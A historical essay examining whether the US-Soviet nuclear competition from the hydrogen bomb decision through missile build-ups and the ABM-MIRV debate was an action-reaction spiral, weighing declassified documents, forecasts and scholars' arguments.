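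The commissioners split three to two against developing the hydrogen bomb, with David Lilienthal, Sumner Pike and Henry Smyth in the majority. Lilienthal, their chairman, sent the president their memorandum in November (*Chairman of the United States Atomic Energy Commission (Lilienthal) to President Truman*, 1949). All five agreed that Soviet scientists could probably build the bomb about as quickly as Americans could, and that programs on both sides "would intensify in a new way the arms race." Smyth pointed out that a decision to hold back was easier to reverse than a decision to go full speed. Gordon Dean objected that a public renunciation would give Moscow a potential monopoly and have "no good effect on the Kremlin." He and Strauss wanted to approach the Soviet government secretly about international control, and to build the bomb if that failed.

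The Joint Chiefs of Staff (1949) wrote on November 23 that it "would be intolerable" for the Soviet Union to have a hydrogen bomb if the United States did not. According to *H-Bomb, Decision to Build*, they also worried that the Soviets might see restraint as weakness and exploit it. Two days later, Strauss's *Letter to President Harry S Truman* (1949) urged the president to develop the bomb with the highest priority. Strauss argued that the Soviets had the technical ability to build it and that "a government of atheists" was unlikely to be talked out of doing so.

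Teller had personal reasons for the same distrust. His friend Lev Landau, a leading Soviet physicist and once an ardent communist, had gone to prison under Stalin in 1938. In *“Different minds” in the jigsaw puzzle of H-bomb story*, Gorelik (2020) quotes Teller's recollection that by 1940 he had "every reason to dislike and distrust the Soviets."

### Truman's decision

On January 31, 1950, Truman announced that work on the hydrogen bomb would continue (Truman, 1950, *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb*). He cited his duty to see that the country could defend itself "against any possible aggressor," and said the work would go on until there was a satisfactory plan for international control. History Today's *The Development of the Hydrogen Bomb* quotes him complaining that the military had "blitzed" him into it, but concludes that he had little doubt about what he would decide.

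Truman did not name the Soviet Union in public, but his secret directive of the same day ordered a review of American strategy in light of the "possible thermonuclear bomb capability of the Soviet Union," which the National Security Council's *NSC 68* quotes in its opening lines. Formally, he had approved only a program to find out whether the bomb was feasible. However, acting defense secretary Foster later recalled in *Intensification of the Thermonuclear Weapons Program* that Truman had ordered work on the means of delivering it to begin at the same time.

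*NSC 68*, which the review produced that April, says that the risk of Soviet pressure or attack would greatly increase if the Soviets had the hydrogen bomb first, and that the Americans could "bring increased pressure on the USSR" if they had it first. Nicholson had reasoned the same way about railways in 1903. A Soviet leader who read the document would have found good reason to want a hydrogen bomb.

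### The two programs side by side

York's article gives the dates and yields of the American tests. The Soviet dates come from German Goncharov, a physicist who worked on the 1955 Soviet bomb and later wrote the program's history using Soviet documents. His *Beginnings of the Soviet H-Bomb Program* covers the years to 1949, and *The Race Accelerates* covers the rest. A megaton is 1,000 kilotons.

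| Date | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| 1942 to 1949 | Theoretical work at low priority | First intelligence reports in 1945; a small theory group from June 1946 |
| June 10, 1948 | | Orders to check whether a hydrogen bomb is feasible; a second theory group |
| January 31, 1950 | Truman announces that work will continue | |
| February 26, 1950 | | Order to develop a hydrogen bomb |
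| November 1, 1952 | "Mike," the first full hydrogen device, 10 megatons | |
| August 12, 1953 | | "Layer Cake," partly fusion, about 400 kilotons |
| March 1, 1954 | "Bravo," 15 megatons, easily adapted for aircraft | |
| November 22, 1955 | | First full hydrogen bomb, in the megaton range, dropped from an aircraft |

The first Soviet inquiries were a response to intelligence about American research. In March 1948 Fuchs handed over a detailed description of the American design, and in April a translation reached Stalin and Beria. They took it as evidence that the Americans might be making major advances, and the June orders followed. In fact the American effort was far smaller than they imagined. It had produced nothing practical, and the design could not have worked.

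Gorelik dates the start of a Soviet crash program to June 1948, a year and a half before Truman's decision, but Goncharov disagrees. The 1948 orders called only for testing what was known about feasibility. In June 1949 Soviet scientists drew up a plan for further work, but Beria made no new decision on it. Within four days of Truman's announcement, the committee in charge of Soviet atomic work met to discuss the hydrogen bomb. Within a month the government had ordered its scientists to develop a one-megaton weapon, with the first test set for June 1952.

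The timing is strong evidence that Truman's announcement prompted the Soviet order, but the announcement was probably not the only reason. Officials could not have set out designs, yields and deadlines in four weeks without the work of the previous two years. In December 1949, before Truman's decision, the head of the Soviet weapons laboratory was recruiting more theorists for the hydrogen bomb group. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Soviet Hydrogen Bomb Program* (2014) offers another explanation, that the Soviets gave the hydrogen bomb high priority because their own atomic test had succeeded in August 1949. The test may well have freed people and money for the next bomb, and the Soviets would probably have decided to build it in 1950 or soon afterward even if Truman had said nothing.

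A month after the American test of November 1952, Beria told Kurchatov in a secret memorandum that the Americans appeared to have tested a hydrogen device, and that the Soviet laboratory must "marshal every effort" to finish its own. The Soviet design, known as the Layer Cake, was already well advanced. Andrei Sakharov, then a young physicist, had thought of it in the fall of 1948. It placed alternating layers of uranium and fusion fuel around an atomic core, and ordinary explosives squeezed the whole assembly. The design worked, but it could not be enlarged indefinitely.

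In 1951 Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found a way to remove the limit on size. In their arrangement, radiation from an atomic bomb compresses a separate charge of fusion fuel before the blast destroys it. American scientists disagreed about how long the Soviets would take to find the same idea. Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical division at Los Alamos during the war, wrote in a secret assessment of May 1952 that the discovery was "largely accidental." He warned that publicly intensifying the American effort would "force the Russians even more" into developing the weapon. In August Teller answered that the idea was only a slight change from what Fuchs had heard in 1946 and that the Soviets might be ahead.

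Soviet documents support part of each assessment. Compression by radiation appeared in the material Fuchs supplied in 1948, but Soviet designers treated it as a backup and did not study it. They also worked until the end of 1953 on the unworkable American design he had described. They arrived at the Teller-Ulam idea on their own in March and April 1954, three years after Teller and Ulam. Goncharov writes that accounts of the Bravo test renewed their search, because a bomb that large proved that an effective method existed.

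### Could the United States have waited?

York, who had directed the Livermore weapons laboratory in the 1950s, concluded that the United States could have followed the committee's advice at little risk, even if the Soviets did not show the same restraint. In his two main scenarios, the Soviets carry on and test the Layer Cake in August 1953, and the United States then starts a crash program of its own. By then the United States would already have a very large atomic bomb, since in November 1952 it tested one of 500 kilotons, somewhat more powerful than the Layer Cake.

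In York's "worst plausible" scenario, the Soviets still test a full hydrogen bomb in November 1955. The real American program took 33 months from Truman's decision to the Mike test. At that pace, a program begun in August 1953 would have reached the same point in the spring of 1956, and York thought that faster computers and the booster research might have brought the date forward to September 1955. At worst, the United States would have been about five months behind. York did not think such a short lag would have mattered, because turning a prototype into a large stock of weapons takes years.

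York thought the Soviets would more likely have needed until 1957 or 1958, because no American test would have shown them that a better design existed. Goncharov's account of how Bravo revived the search, published two decades after York's article, supports this. But the delay might have been shorter than York supposed. In January 1954, six weeks before Bravo, Sakharov and his colleague Zeldovich had already proposed using an atomic bomb to compress a separate fusion charge, though they expected hot gas rather than radiation to compress it.

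In York's best case, the bomb would have come late enough for Eisenhower and Khrushchev to agree to control it, as they were more interested in arms limits than Truman and Stalin had been. He put the chance of this well below 50 percent, but thought the benefit would have justified a small risk.

By contrast, Sakharov, by 1989 a longtime dissident and Nobel Peace Prize winner, thought the arguments for Teller's position were very strong. In a passage Gorelik quotes, he wrote that Stalin and Beria already understood the weapon's potential and would not have given it up. They would have taken an American halt, temporary or permanent, for a "deceptive, distracting maneuver" or for "stupidity or weakness." In either case, they would have continued their work and tried to exploit the mistake.

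Sakharov knew the Soviet weapons program from the inside, and his description fits Beria's earlier suspicion that Britain had planted the MAUD report. But he was a junior physicist in 1949, and Gorelik notes that Sakharov never saw some of the most important documents. He was judging Stalin's and Beria's characters forty years later, not reporting a discussion he had heard.

If Sakharov was right, York's best case was very unlikely, and the majority had little hope of leading by example. York's main argument still holds, because it assumes that the Soviets would have continued. It would fail only if American restraint had made the Soviets faster, which seems unlikely. The Layer Cake was more than a year late even though the government treated it as urgent, and after 1953 the main obstacle was a missing idea, which more pressure from Beria or his successors could not supply.

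A mutual pledge is harder to judge, because Truman went ahead without offering the one Fermi and Rabi proposed or trying the secret approach that even Dean and Strauss had wanted to make first. There was therefore no Soviet answer to either. Holloway told the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History that Russia has released very extensive sources on this period. Goncharov used them to reconstruct the order of decisions, but his articles do not include anything Stalin or Beria said about Truman's announcement.

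## The missile build-ups, 1957 to 1972

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested the first intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a land-based missile that can reach another continent. On October 4 a rocket of the same design put Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, into orbit. Over the next four years many Americans came to believe in a "missile gap," meaning that the Soviet Union had or would soon have a large lead in ICBMs, though it had only four ICBM launchers at the end of 1960. The United States went on to build about a thousand, and the Soviet Union then built about fifteen hundred.

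### The missile gap

The first Soviet ICBM, which NATO called the SS-6, worked well as a space rocket but poorly as a weapon. *The Evolution of Soviet Strategic Arms, 1945-1972* (Gorton, 1980) reports that it needed nearly an hour of preparation before launch and was too big to protect in an underground silo. A missile launched from the United States could reach the Soviet Union in about half an hour, so it could destroy an SS-6 on the ground. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, wrote in his memoirs that the rocket also needed guidance stations every 500 kilometers along its route, and that it was only "a symbolic counterthreat to the United States." He built very few and, while waiting for a better design, spent more on medium-range missiles, which could reach Europe.

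In public Khrushchev gave the opposite impression. He later admitted that it "always sounded good" to claim that Soviet missiles could hit a fly at any distance. Gorton thinks he boasted to save money, because a country that seemed strong could get results from diplomacy without paying for the weapons. His threats alarmed the Americans, but he was trying to spend less on arms. In January 1960 he announced that he would cut the armed forces by a third and rely on nuclear missiles.

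American intelligence agencies had seen little of the Soviet interior, and they based their forecasts largely on what they thought Soviet factories could produce. In 1960 the CIA expected the Soviet Union to have 150 ICBMs on launchers by mid-1961 and 400 by mid-1963, according to *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961). The Army and Navy expected 50 by the first date and 200 by the second. The Air Force, which would operate any ICBMs the United States built in response, gave the highest forecasts, 200 and 700.

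John F. Kennedy made the gap an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign. In a later interview, WGBH's *Robert McNamara gaining defense expertise*, McNamara recalled that he had not understood at the time that the Air Force and the CIA had separate estimates. Gorton argues that President Eisenhower could have ended the scare by publishing photographs from U-2 spy planes after the Soviets shot one down in May 1960, since the flights were no longer secret. But the photographs had evidently not settled the matter even inside the government, because the CIA was still forecasting 150 missiles that year.

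Satellite photographs settled whether there was a missile gap. The first successful Corona spy satellite returned its film in August 1960. In January 1961 McNamara, the new defense secretary, went through the photographs himself with his deputy Roswell Gilpatric, who had firmly believed in the gap. They found no launchers, according to Military Wiki. *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961, published by the State Department's Office of the Historian), a joint intelligence estimate from September, put the Soviet force at 10 to 25 launchers. The low figure allowed for little more than the test range at Tyuratam and one other site. The Air Force dissented, saying that the Soviets already had about 50 launchers and would have about 250 by mid-1963.

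The agencies also counted 250 to 300 launchers for medium-range missiles, most of them within range of Europe, and admitted that they had underestimated how many of these Soviet planners wanted. The Soviet Union was building missiles quickly, as the Americans had believed, but it was aiming them mainly at Europe rather than the United States.

### Why the United States kept building

The two main American missile programs, Polaris and Minuteman, began before Kennedy took office. The first submarine armed with Polaris missiles went on patrol on November 15, 1960. Minuteman, a solid-fuel ICBM that could be kept in a buried silo and launched at short notice, first went on alert on October 27, 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis. Norris and Cochran (1997), in *US-USSR/Russian Strategic Offensive Nuclear Forces, 1945-1996*, date the thousandth Minuteman to April 21, 1967. With 54 larger Titan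 II missiles, the United States had 1,054 ICBMs, plus 656 missiles on 41 submarines.

Kennedy's advisers knew by September 1961 that the missile gap did not exist, and they could still have settled for a much smaller force. They did not, partly because the new estimate lowered only the count of missiles the Soviets already had. The intelligence agencies still believed that Soviet leaders wanted several hundred ICBMs as soon as they could get them, and thought the Soviets could add 100 or even 150 launchers a year from about 1963. McNamara's department also completed its recommendations to Kennedy on missile forces for 1963 to 1967 in September 1961.

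Khrushchev made the forecast more believable by threatening the Western position in Berlin that summer, even though American missiles and bombers far outnumbered his. Gorton writes that the Kennedy administration thought he might start a war regardless of the odds, and wanted a force that could survive the worst Soviet attack and still destroy the Soviet Union.

McNamara (1967), in *Mutual Deterrence*, argued that security depended on assuming a "worst plausible case" and being able to cope with it. But he conceded that year that American superiority was greater than his department had planned and the country needed. He said the United States would not have built so large an arsenal if it had known more about Soviet plans in 1961.

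McNamara had no reason to exaggerate this mistake, since it was his own. His admission is good evidence that an inflated forecast helped set the size of the American force. The forecast may not have been the only reason for the build-up, since the Air Force and Navy wanted the missiles and Kennedy had just won an election by promising to close the gap.

### The Soviet build-up

The figures below are year-end launcher counts from Norris and Cochran's *US-USSR Strategic Offensive Nuclear Forces, 1946-1989*, which is based mostly on American government documents.

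| Year | US ICBMs | Soviet ICBMs |
|---|---|---|
| 1959 | 6 | 0 |
| 1960 | 12 | 4 |
| 1961 | 57 | 10 |
| 1962 | 203 | 30 |
| 1963 | 597 | 80 |
| 1964 | 907 | 180 |
| 1965 | 854 | 225 |
| 1966 | 1,004 | 333 |
| 1967 | 1,054 | 701 |
| 1968 | 1,054 | 909 |
| 1969 | 1,054 | 1,053 |
| 1970 | 1,054 | 1,361 |
| 1971 | 1,054 | 1,511 |
| 1972 | 1,054 | 1,547 |

The American total dips in 1965 because the Air Force retired its older Atlas and Titan I missiles. The early Soviet numbers are less certain, but every estimate shows a large American lead. For the Cuban missile crisis, Portland State University's *U.S.-USSR Strategic Forces, 1962* gives 44 Soviet ICBMs and 156 American ones, while Norris and Cochran count only 30 Soviet ICBMs two months later.

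In 1962 Khrushchev tried to overcome this inferiority cheaply by placing medium- and intermediate-range missiles in Cuba, where they could reach the United States. Kennedy blockaded the island and Khrushchev withdrew them. Two years later his colleagues removed him from power. In Gorton's account, the new leaders decided in 1965 to catch up with the United States and wrote the decision into the five-year plan that the Communist Party adopted at its 1966 congress. The Soviet Union then mass-produced two new missiles, the heavy SS-9 and the smaller SS-11. In 1967 alone it added 368 launchers.

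Much of the earlier growth had nothing to do with the Cuban missile crisis. By 1963 American analysts had identified 18 Soviet ICBM complexes, with about 220 launchers finished or under construction, according to an estimate published by the Office of the Historian. The Soviets had begun all 18 complexes before December 1961, almost a year before the crisis. Norris and Cochran put the peak strength of the two missiles deployed there, the SS-7 and SS-8, at 197 and 23, or 220 in total. About 220 of the 1,547 launchers that the Soviet Union had in 1972 were therefore begun before the crisis, and the other 1,300 or so came from later decisions.

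Gorton gives two reasons for the Soviet decision of 1965, American superiority and the new nuclear threat from China, which had tested its first bomb the year before. At the end of 1964 the United States had 907 ICBMs and the Soviet Union had 180. The effect of this gap is hard to separate from that of the humiliation of 1962, because Soviet leaders could blame the retreat from Cuba on their shortage of missiles. According to American accounts, Vasily Kuznetsov, a Soviet deputy foreign minister, told the American negotiator John McCloy soon afterward that the Americans would never be able to do this to them again. Gorton was writing in 1980, mainly from secondary works and with the Soviet archives closed, and inferred the 1965 decision from budgets, appointments and published debates among officers. The evidence of what Soviet leaders told one another is much weaker for the missile build-up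 than for the atomic bomb.

Soviet military spending gives some support to the view that the Soviet reaction began before the Cuban missile crisis. Jennings (1974), in *The US/Soviet Arms Competition*, found large increases in 1961 to 1963 and again in 1967 to 1969. The first began in the year Kennedy took office and expanded the American program, but the Berlin crisis also occurred that year. Jennings classed 1961 to 1968 as a moderate arms race, a label that requires one side's arms to grow by at least 5 percent a year for three years and the other side's to grow correspondingly soon after. Richardson's equations show that such growth could come from either a spiral or two independent build-ups.

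The production schedule points to causes inside the Soviet Union. The factories for the SS-9 and SS-11 dated from an economic plan that began in 1959, so by 1966 the leadership had new plants to use as well as a rival to match. Production rose after the 1966 congress and stopped abruptly in 1971, the year of the next one. Nothing about the American ICBM force changed in 1971, so the missiles appear to have been ordered once, in a fixed number, and built until the order was filled. The government also expanded the army, navy and air defenses in the same years, though Minuteman gave it no reason to buy more tanks. Gorton describes the wider expansion as giving every branch of the military what it wanted, after Khrushchev had angered most of them with his cuts.

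A wish for parity explains why the Soviet Union built more ICBMs better than it explains how many it built. At the end of 1969 it had 1,053, one fewer than the United States, and it later added almost 500 more. Soviet planners could argue that ICBMs were only part of the balance. The United States had more submarine missiles and bombers, and in 1969 it had 4,986 strategic warheads to the Soviet Union's 1,815. Soviet planners also had other enemies to consider. Of the 1,527 launchers that American intelligence counted in October 1972, 120 may have been for targets in Europe, according to the CIA's *Soviet Forces for Intercontinental Attack*.

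The American build-up probably made the Soviet ICBM program much larger, though it did not cause the program, which began earlier. If Soviet leaders had faced 200 American missiles in 1965 instead of 854, they would have had a weaker case for building 1,300 more of their own. How much weaker is a guess, because China, the military services and the new factories would still have given them reasons to build.

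### Wohlstetter's test of the forecasts

In 1974 the strategist Albert Wohlstetter published two articles in *Foreign Policy* denying that there was a strategic arms race. He was answering a popular account that American officials routinely overestimated future Soviet forces, built too many weapons to match them, and so provoked the Soviets to build more.

Wohlstetter tested the first step by comparing the forecasts that defense secretaries had given Congress in their annual reports since 1962 with what the Soviets eventually deployed. Each forecast gave a range for the number of Soviet ICBMs, submarine missiles or bombers at some later date. The Soviet force turned out larger than the middle of the range in 49 of the 51 comparisons, and larger than the top of the range in 42. If the forecasters had been equally likely to guess too high or too low, about 25 of the 51 results would have been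 above the middle.

Other documents from the period show the same error. In 1965 the intelligence agencies forecast 514 to 582 Soviet ICBM launchers for fiscal year 1968 (July 1967 to June 1968). McNamara thought this too low and, in a *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson*, raised it to between 600 and 700. The next table compares these forecasts with earlier and later ones and with the actual numbers, which come from Norris and Cochran. The last forecast comes from a memorandum held by the National Security Archive.

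| Forecast | Date it was for | Predicted ICBMs | Actual ICBMs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIA, 1960 | Mid-1961 | 150 | 10 at the end of 1961 |
| CIA, 1960 | Mid-1963 | 400 | 80 at the end of 1963 |
| Joint estimate, September 1961 | Mid-1963 | 75 to 125 | 80 at the end of 1963 |
| Joint estimate, 1965 | Fiscal year 1968 | 514 to 582 | 701 at the end of 1967 |
| McNamara's revision | Fiscal year 1968 | 600 to 700 | 701 at the end of 1967 |
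| Defense Department, mid-1960s | 1971 | 660 to 1,000 | 1,361 at the end of 1970 |

Wohlstetter's result is a serious problem for the popular account. If American officials expected fewer Soviet missiles than actually appeared, exaggerated forecasts cannot explain what the United States built in those years. The American response to the new Soviet missiles is also hard to fit into a simple spiral, because the United States held its ICBM force at 1,054 while the Soviet force more than doubled.

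Wohlstetter's test, however, starts in 1962, just after the worst overestimates. In 1960 even the Army and Navy, which had the lowest forecast, expected 50 Soviet ICBMs by mid-1961, five times as many as the Soviets had at the end of 1961. Their figure of 200 for mid-1963 was also far too high. These forecasts were circulating when the United States was deciding how many Minuteman and Polaris missiles to buy, and McNamara's admission was about what he had believed in 1961. So Wohlstetter showed that overestimates did not sustain the American build-up through the later 1960s, but his test leaves open whether they helped start it.

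The 51 comparisons also overlap. Forecasts for 1970 made in two successive years would both miss the same SS-11s, so the comparisons amount to repeated observations of one large surprise that officials were slow to absorb. The bias was real, but the comparisons are weaker evidence of a lasting habit than 51 separate mistakes would be.

More importantly, the American underestimates are consistent with a spiral. If Soviet leaders built more missiles because of Minuteman, and American forecasters did not foresee that reaction, the forecasts would have been too low. The historian Michael Howard, in a passage quoted by Zarate and Sokolski (2009) in *Nuclear Heuristics*, thought Wohlstetter "tore to pieces" the belief that Soviet weapons policy was simply a response to an American threat. But comparing American forecasts with Soviet deployments cannot show why the Soviets deployed the missiles.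 Arguing that they had their own reasons requires other evidence, such as the timing of their five-year plans.

The argument continued in the Arms Control Association's *Readers Continue the 1974 Wohlstetter-Warnke Debate* (2019). Paul S. Warnke, the grandson of an arms control official who had opposed Wohlstetter in the 1970s, accused Wohlstetter of cherry-picking by counting missiles but ignoring their quality. Warnke also wrote that the Johnson and Nixon administrations had regularly overestimated the accuracy of Soviet ICBMs and Soviet progress on multiple warheads. Gregory Jones, who had prepared many of the figures for the 1974 articles, wrote in response to an earlier Warnke article that Wohlstetter had wanted only to supply facts and had favored cutting both sides to equal, lower totals.

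Jones also defended Wohlstetter's claim that the number of American strategic nuclear weapons had been falling. By Norris and Cochran's figures, this is true of missiles and bombers, which together fell from 2,268 in 1967 to 2,106 in 1974 as the Air Force retired old bombers. But the warheads they carried rose from 5,330 to 9,587, because the United States was putting several on each missile. Warnke's argument is stronger on this point, since a Soviet planner worried about an attack would have cared more about the warheads.

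### The American ceiling of 1967

The United States stopped adding ICBMs in 1967, five years before any agreement required it, so the years from 1967 to 1972 are a partial test of unilateral restraint. The Soviet Union kept building after it drew level, and stopped only at about the time of SALT I, the 1972 agreement that froze the number of missile launchers on both sides. The freeze left the Soviet Union with roughly 500 more ICBMs than the United States.

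Believers in the deterrence model can fairly cite the American pause as evidence, since the Soviets used it to get ahead in launchers. But the United States had stopped only after building more than it needed, and it was already developing multiple warheads, which would enlarge its force without adding launchers. Soviet leaders therefore had little reason to see the American ceiling as a concession. A better moment for restraint was the autumn of 1961, when satellites had shown that the Soviet Union had only a handful of ICBMs and the United States had fewer than 60. Khrushchev still wanted a cheap missile force then, though he was also using the threat of Soviet missiles to push the West out of Berlin.

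## Missile defenses and multiple warheads, 1962 to 1979

While building missiles, both superpowers also worked on defenses against each other's. The Soviet Union began building a missile defense around Moscow in about 1962. In the same year, American engineers worked out how one missile could send several warheads to separate targets. A common account holds that the Soviet defense prompted the United States to build these warheads, which then prompted the Soviet Union to build its own. The second claim has better support than the first.

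### Why a defense can provoke more offense

Suppose country A has 100 missiles with one warhead each and relies on them to retaliate. Country B builds anti-ballistic missiles to intercept them. In 1959 the US Army planned to fire three interceptors at each incoming missile, and if B does the same, it needs 300. A then replaces the warhead on each missile with three smaller ones. B now faces 300 warheads and needs 900 interceptors, although A has added no missiles.

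Even 900 interceptors would leave B worse protected than before. If each has a 70 percent chance of destroying its target, independently of the others, a warhead gets past three of them 2.7 percent of the time (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3).

| Warheads attacking | Interceptors | Interceptors per warhead | Warheads expected to get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 300 | 3 | About 3 |
| 300 | 300 | 1 | 90 |
| 300 | 900 | 3 | About 8 |
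| 300 | 1,200 | 4 | About 2 |

B needs even more interceptors if each one can protect only the city where it stands. A can aim its whole force at one city, and B does not know which, so B must defend every city against all of it. For ten cities, that takes 3,000 interceptors against the original missiles and 9,000 against the new ones.

In a draft memorandum to President Johnson in late 1966, McNamara applied the same argument to real forces. His department had designed two versions of Nike-X, the American ABM system then in development. Both would cover the whole country thinly, with additional short-range interceptors around 25 cities in one version and 50 in the other. He estimated how many Americans would die in an all-out war in 1976 if the Soviets struck first.

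| American defense | Cost to build | Deaths if the Soviets do not react | Deaths if they do |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 100 million | |
| 25 cities | $9.9 billion | 15 million | 90 million |
| 50 cities | $19.4 billion | 10 million | 75 million |

In the last column, the Soviets react by adding 200 mobile missiles against the smaller defense and 650 against the larger. McNamara thought they were virtually certain to react, because they needed a retaliatory force as much as the Americans did.

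The cost to the Soviets of offsetting an American missile defense depended on how many Americans they thought they had to be able to kill. If 22 million was enough, they could cancel each dollar of American defense for 25 cents. At 44 million they would have to spend a dollar, and at 66 million about $1.67. The offense therefore had the cost advantage only if Soviet leaders would settle for a fairly modest threat. McNamara also assumed that Nike-X would work well, and he expected its real cost to be 50 to 100 percent higher than the estimate.

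### Galosh and Tallinn

Soviet leaders had wanted a missile defense for years. According to a CIA compilation of Soviet statements, Khrushchev told an American reporter in 1961 that one group of Soviet scientists had started looking for ways to stop ICBMs when another group started building them. If so, Soviet work on missile defense began well before the United States had many ICBMs.

The Moscow interceptor, which Western analysts named Galosh, was a large missile meant to destroy warheads above the atmosphere with a nuclear explosion of several megatons. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *History of Russia's Anti-ballistic Missile (ABM) System* (2002) describes a plan for 128 interceptors at eight sites, of which the Soviets had completed 64 at four sites by 1969 or 1970. They had designed the system in 1959 to stop six to eight ICBMs, a plausible attack at the time. Nuclear explosions,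 including those of its own interceptors, could blind its radars, and missiles from some directions could arrive undetected.

Soviet officials expected little of the missile defense system. According to an internal Soviet memorandum from 1985, published by Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2012), even the improved version that went on duty in 1979 could intercept only "a single ballistic missile from some directions," probably meaning a single warhead.

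In May 1966 Spurgeon Keeny of the National Security Council staff wrote that a very small number of missiles carrying decoys and chaff (strips that confuse radar) could probably overwhelm the Moscow system. The Air Force nevertheless had more than 100 Minuteman missiles, over a tenth of American ICBMs, aimed at Soviet missile defense sites by early 1968, according to a declassified Air Force history cited in Unredacted's *Missile Defenses Then and Now*.

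The second system turned out not to be a missile defense. In the mid-1960s American intelligence found a line of launch sites across the northwestern approaches to the Soviet Union and called them the Tallinn system, after the capital of Estonia. McNamara told Johnson that his analysts disagreed about its purpose. Its layout and radars suited a defense against fast, high-flying bombers. But American B-52s would have flown in low, where the system could not hit them, so some analysts suspected that it was also meant to stop missiles.

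By October 1968 the Soviets had about 60 of these complexes. The intelligence agencies now judged that the missile, the SA-5, was an anti-aircraft weapon that probably could not stop a warhead, though they could not completely rule that out. They found no ABMs outside Moscow (Office of the Historian, *Soviet Strategic Air and Missile Defenses*, 1968). The United States had meanwhile been planning against a much larger defense. In 1965 American analysts thought that by 1975 the Soviets could protect 20 to 30 areas containing a quarter of their population and more than half of their industry, according to a CIA document. McNamara advised Johnson to assume that the major Soviet cities would have some kind of defense by the early 1970s, but the Soviets never built one outside Moscow.

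### McNamara's speech and Rathjens's theory

In June 1967, at a summit in Glassboro, New Jersey, McNamara explained to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, why missile defenses would speed up the arms race. The National Security Archive (2021) describes Kosygin as "bemused." Many Soviet officials thought defense was moral and offense was not.

McNamara made the argument in public in San Francisco on September 18. If the United States built a heavy ABM system, he said, the Soviets would be "strongly motivated" to increase their offensive forces until they had canceled it out. He called this the "action-reaction phenomenon." The University of Toronto's *U.S. Department of Defense Press Release* records that in the same speech he nevertheless announced that the United States would build a light ABM system to defend against China.

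Halperin (2011), in *The Decision to Deploy the ABM*, calls the speech the most puzzling event in the American decision. McNamara was under pressure from the Joint Chiefs, who had recommended defending 25 cities, and from Congress, which in 1966 had provided about $168 million to prepare for production. A light system was the least he could offer them, and he also saw some use for it. He had told Johnson that it might keep American deaths from a Chinese attack below two million if China had 75 missiles, and perhaps prevent them altogether if it had no more than 25.

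In August Johnson's adviser Walt Rostow reminded him that, besides defending against China, the system would also protect Minuteman missiles "to a significant degree" against a Soviet attack (Rostow (1967), in *Memorandum From the President’s Special Assistant (Rostow) to President Johnson*). Defending silos need not have alarmed Moscow, since it would only have helped the United States retaliate. But the thin layer of long-range interceptors covered the whole country, and Soviet planners had to consider that the United States might thicken it.

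George Rathjens, an MIT scientist who had served on defense science panels, stated the theory more fully in *The Dynamics of the Arms Race* (1969), published in the April issue of *Scientific American*. According to the article's summary, recent American and Soviet decisions might only make both countries less secure. Rathjens blamed uncertainty, and in a passage quoted by Arms Control Wonk (2014), he called reducing it "a sine qua non to curtailing the arms race."

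Tallinn is a good example of what worried him. New missiles take years to develop, so a government that waits for proof of a rival's defense may have no answer when the defense is ready. American planners therefore prepared for the defense the Soviets might have in ten years, and the Soviets would have to respond to those preparations whether or not they had ever planned one.

### Where MIRV came from

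A missile with multiple independently targetable reentry vehicles (MIRV) carries several warheads and sends each to its own target. After the main rockets burn out, a small steerable stage called the bus releases the warheads one at a time, turning and changing speed slightly between releases so that each warhead follows a different path.

American engineers proposed multiple warheads in 1957 but had no way to aim them separately. By 1962 they had the parts they needed. The National Security Archive's *Multiple Independently Targetable Reentry Vehicles (MIRVs)* traces the bus, the stage that releases each warhead toward its own target, to two space vehicles, Able-Star and Transtage, that could put several satellites into different orbits. Weapons laboratories had also made hydrogen bombs small enough for a Minuteman missile to carry several.

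In the fall of 1964 the Defense Department decided to develop MIRVs for Minuteman and for the Navy's next submarine missile, later named Poseidon. In 1966 it approved a larger third stage for Minuteman, which could then lift three warheads. Flight tests began in 1968. Minuteman III entered service in June 1970, and Poseidon followed in 1971.

### Did Soviet defenses cause MIRV?

The best source on American motives is Ruchonnet's *MIRV* (1976), a classified history from the Livermore weapons laboratory that was released in 1997. Ruchonnet gives two principal reasons for the multiple-warhead program. The United States wanted to get warheads past Soviet defenses, and it needed more warheads because its list of targets kept growing. He considered each reason sufficient by itself.

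Officials told Congress in 1968 and 1969 that MIRV did not begin as a response to Soviet missile defenses. John Foster, the Pentagon's research director, said that planners in 1961 and 1962 had counted more aim points in the Soviet Union than the United States would have Minuteman missiles. By his account, they thought of MIRV to cover the extra targets and found afterward that it would also work against ABMs. Melvin Laird, Nixon's first defense secretary, said MIRV "was not related to Galosh," because Congress had been paying for the research before anyone knew that the Soviets were deploying that ABM system.

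*The Origin of MIRV* overrates both statements, which it reprints, when it treats them as very strong evidence that Soviet defenses were not the driving force. Laird's dates rule out Galosh as the original cause, but Americans expected some kind of Soviet defense long before they saw one at Moscow. Ruchonnet writes that they assumed in the late 1950s that the Soviets were working on missile defense and had confirmation in 1960. The first proposals for decoys date from 1955. Foster and Laird also had a reason to play down ABMs, since Congress might have canceled MIRV if its only purpose was to defeat a defense that diplomats were about to limit.

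According to the physicist Richard Garwin, McNamara wanted MIRV because the Soviets might one day build an ABM system, while the military wanted to destroy more targets. MIRV also helped McNamara in his arguments with the Joint Chiefs. He could use it to show that an attacker could beat an ABM system cheaply, and it gave the Air Force more warheads without more missiles, so he could keep Minuteman at 1,000.

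The military case for multiple warheads was strong even without a Soviet missile defense. Paul Nitze, a senior defense official, told Congress in 1967 that ten 50-kiloton warheads would destroy ten times as many airfields and other unprotected targets as one 10-megaton warhead, and up to 1.7 times as many hardened silos. The ten smaller warheads together would release only a twentieth as much energy.

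Later US decisions are better evidence of why the country built MIRV than the testimony is. By October 1968 US intelligence agencies had found no ABMs outside Moscow, but the United States still deployed MIRVs. In 1972 a treaty removed the threat of a nationwide Soviet defense, yet Garwin recalled of MIRVs, "We did not really consider giving them up." If Soviet defenses had been the only reason for MIRV, the program should have shrunk at one of those points. Fear of a large Soviet defense probably contributed to McNamara's decisions to approve MIRV in 1964 and speed it up in 1966, but the United States would very likely have built it anyway.

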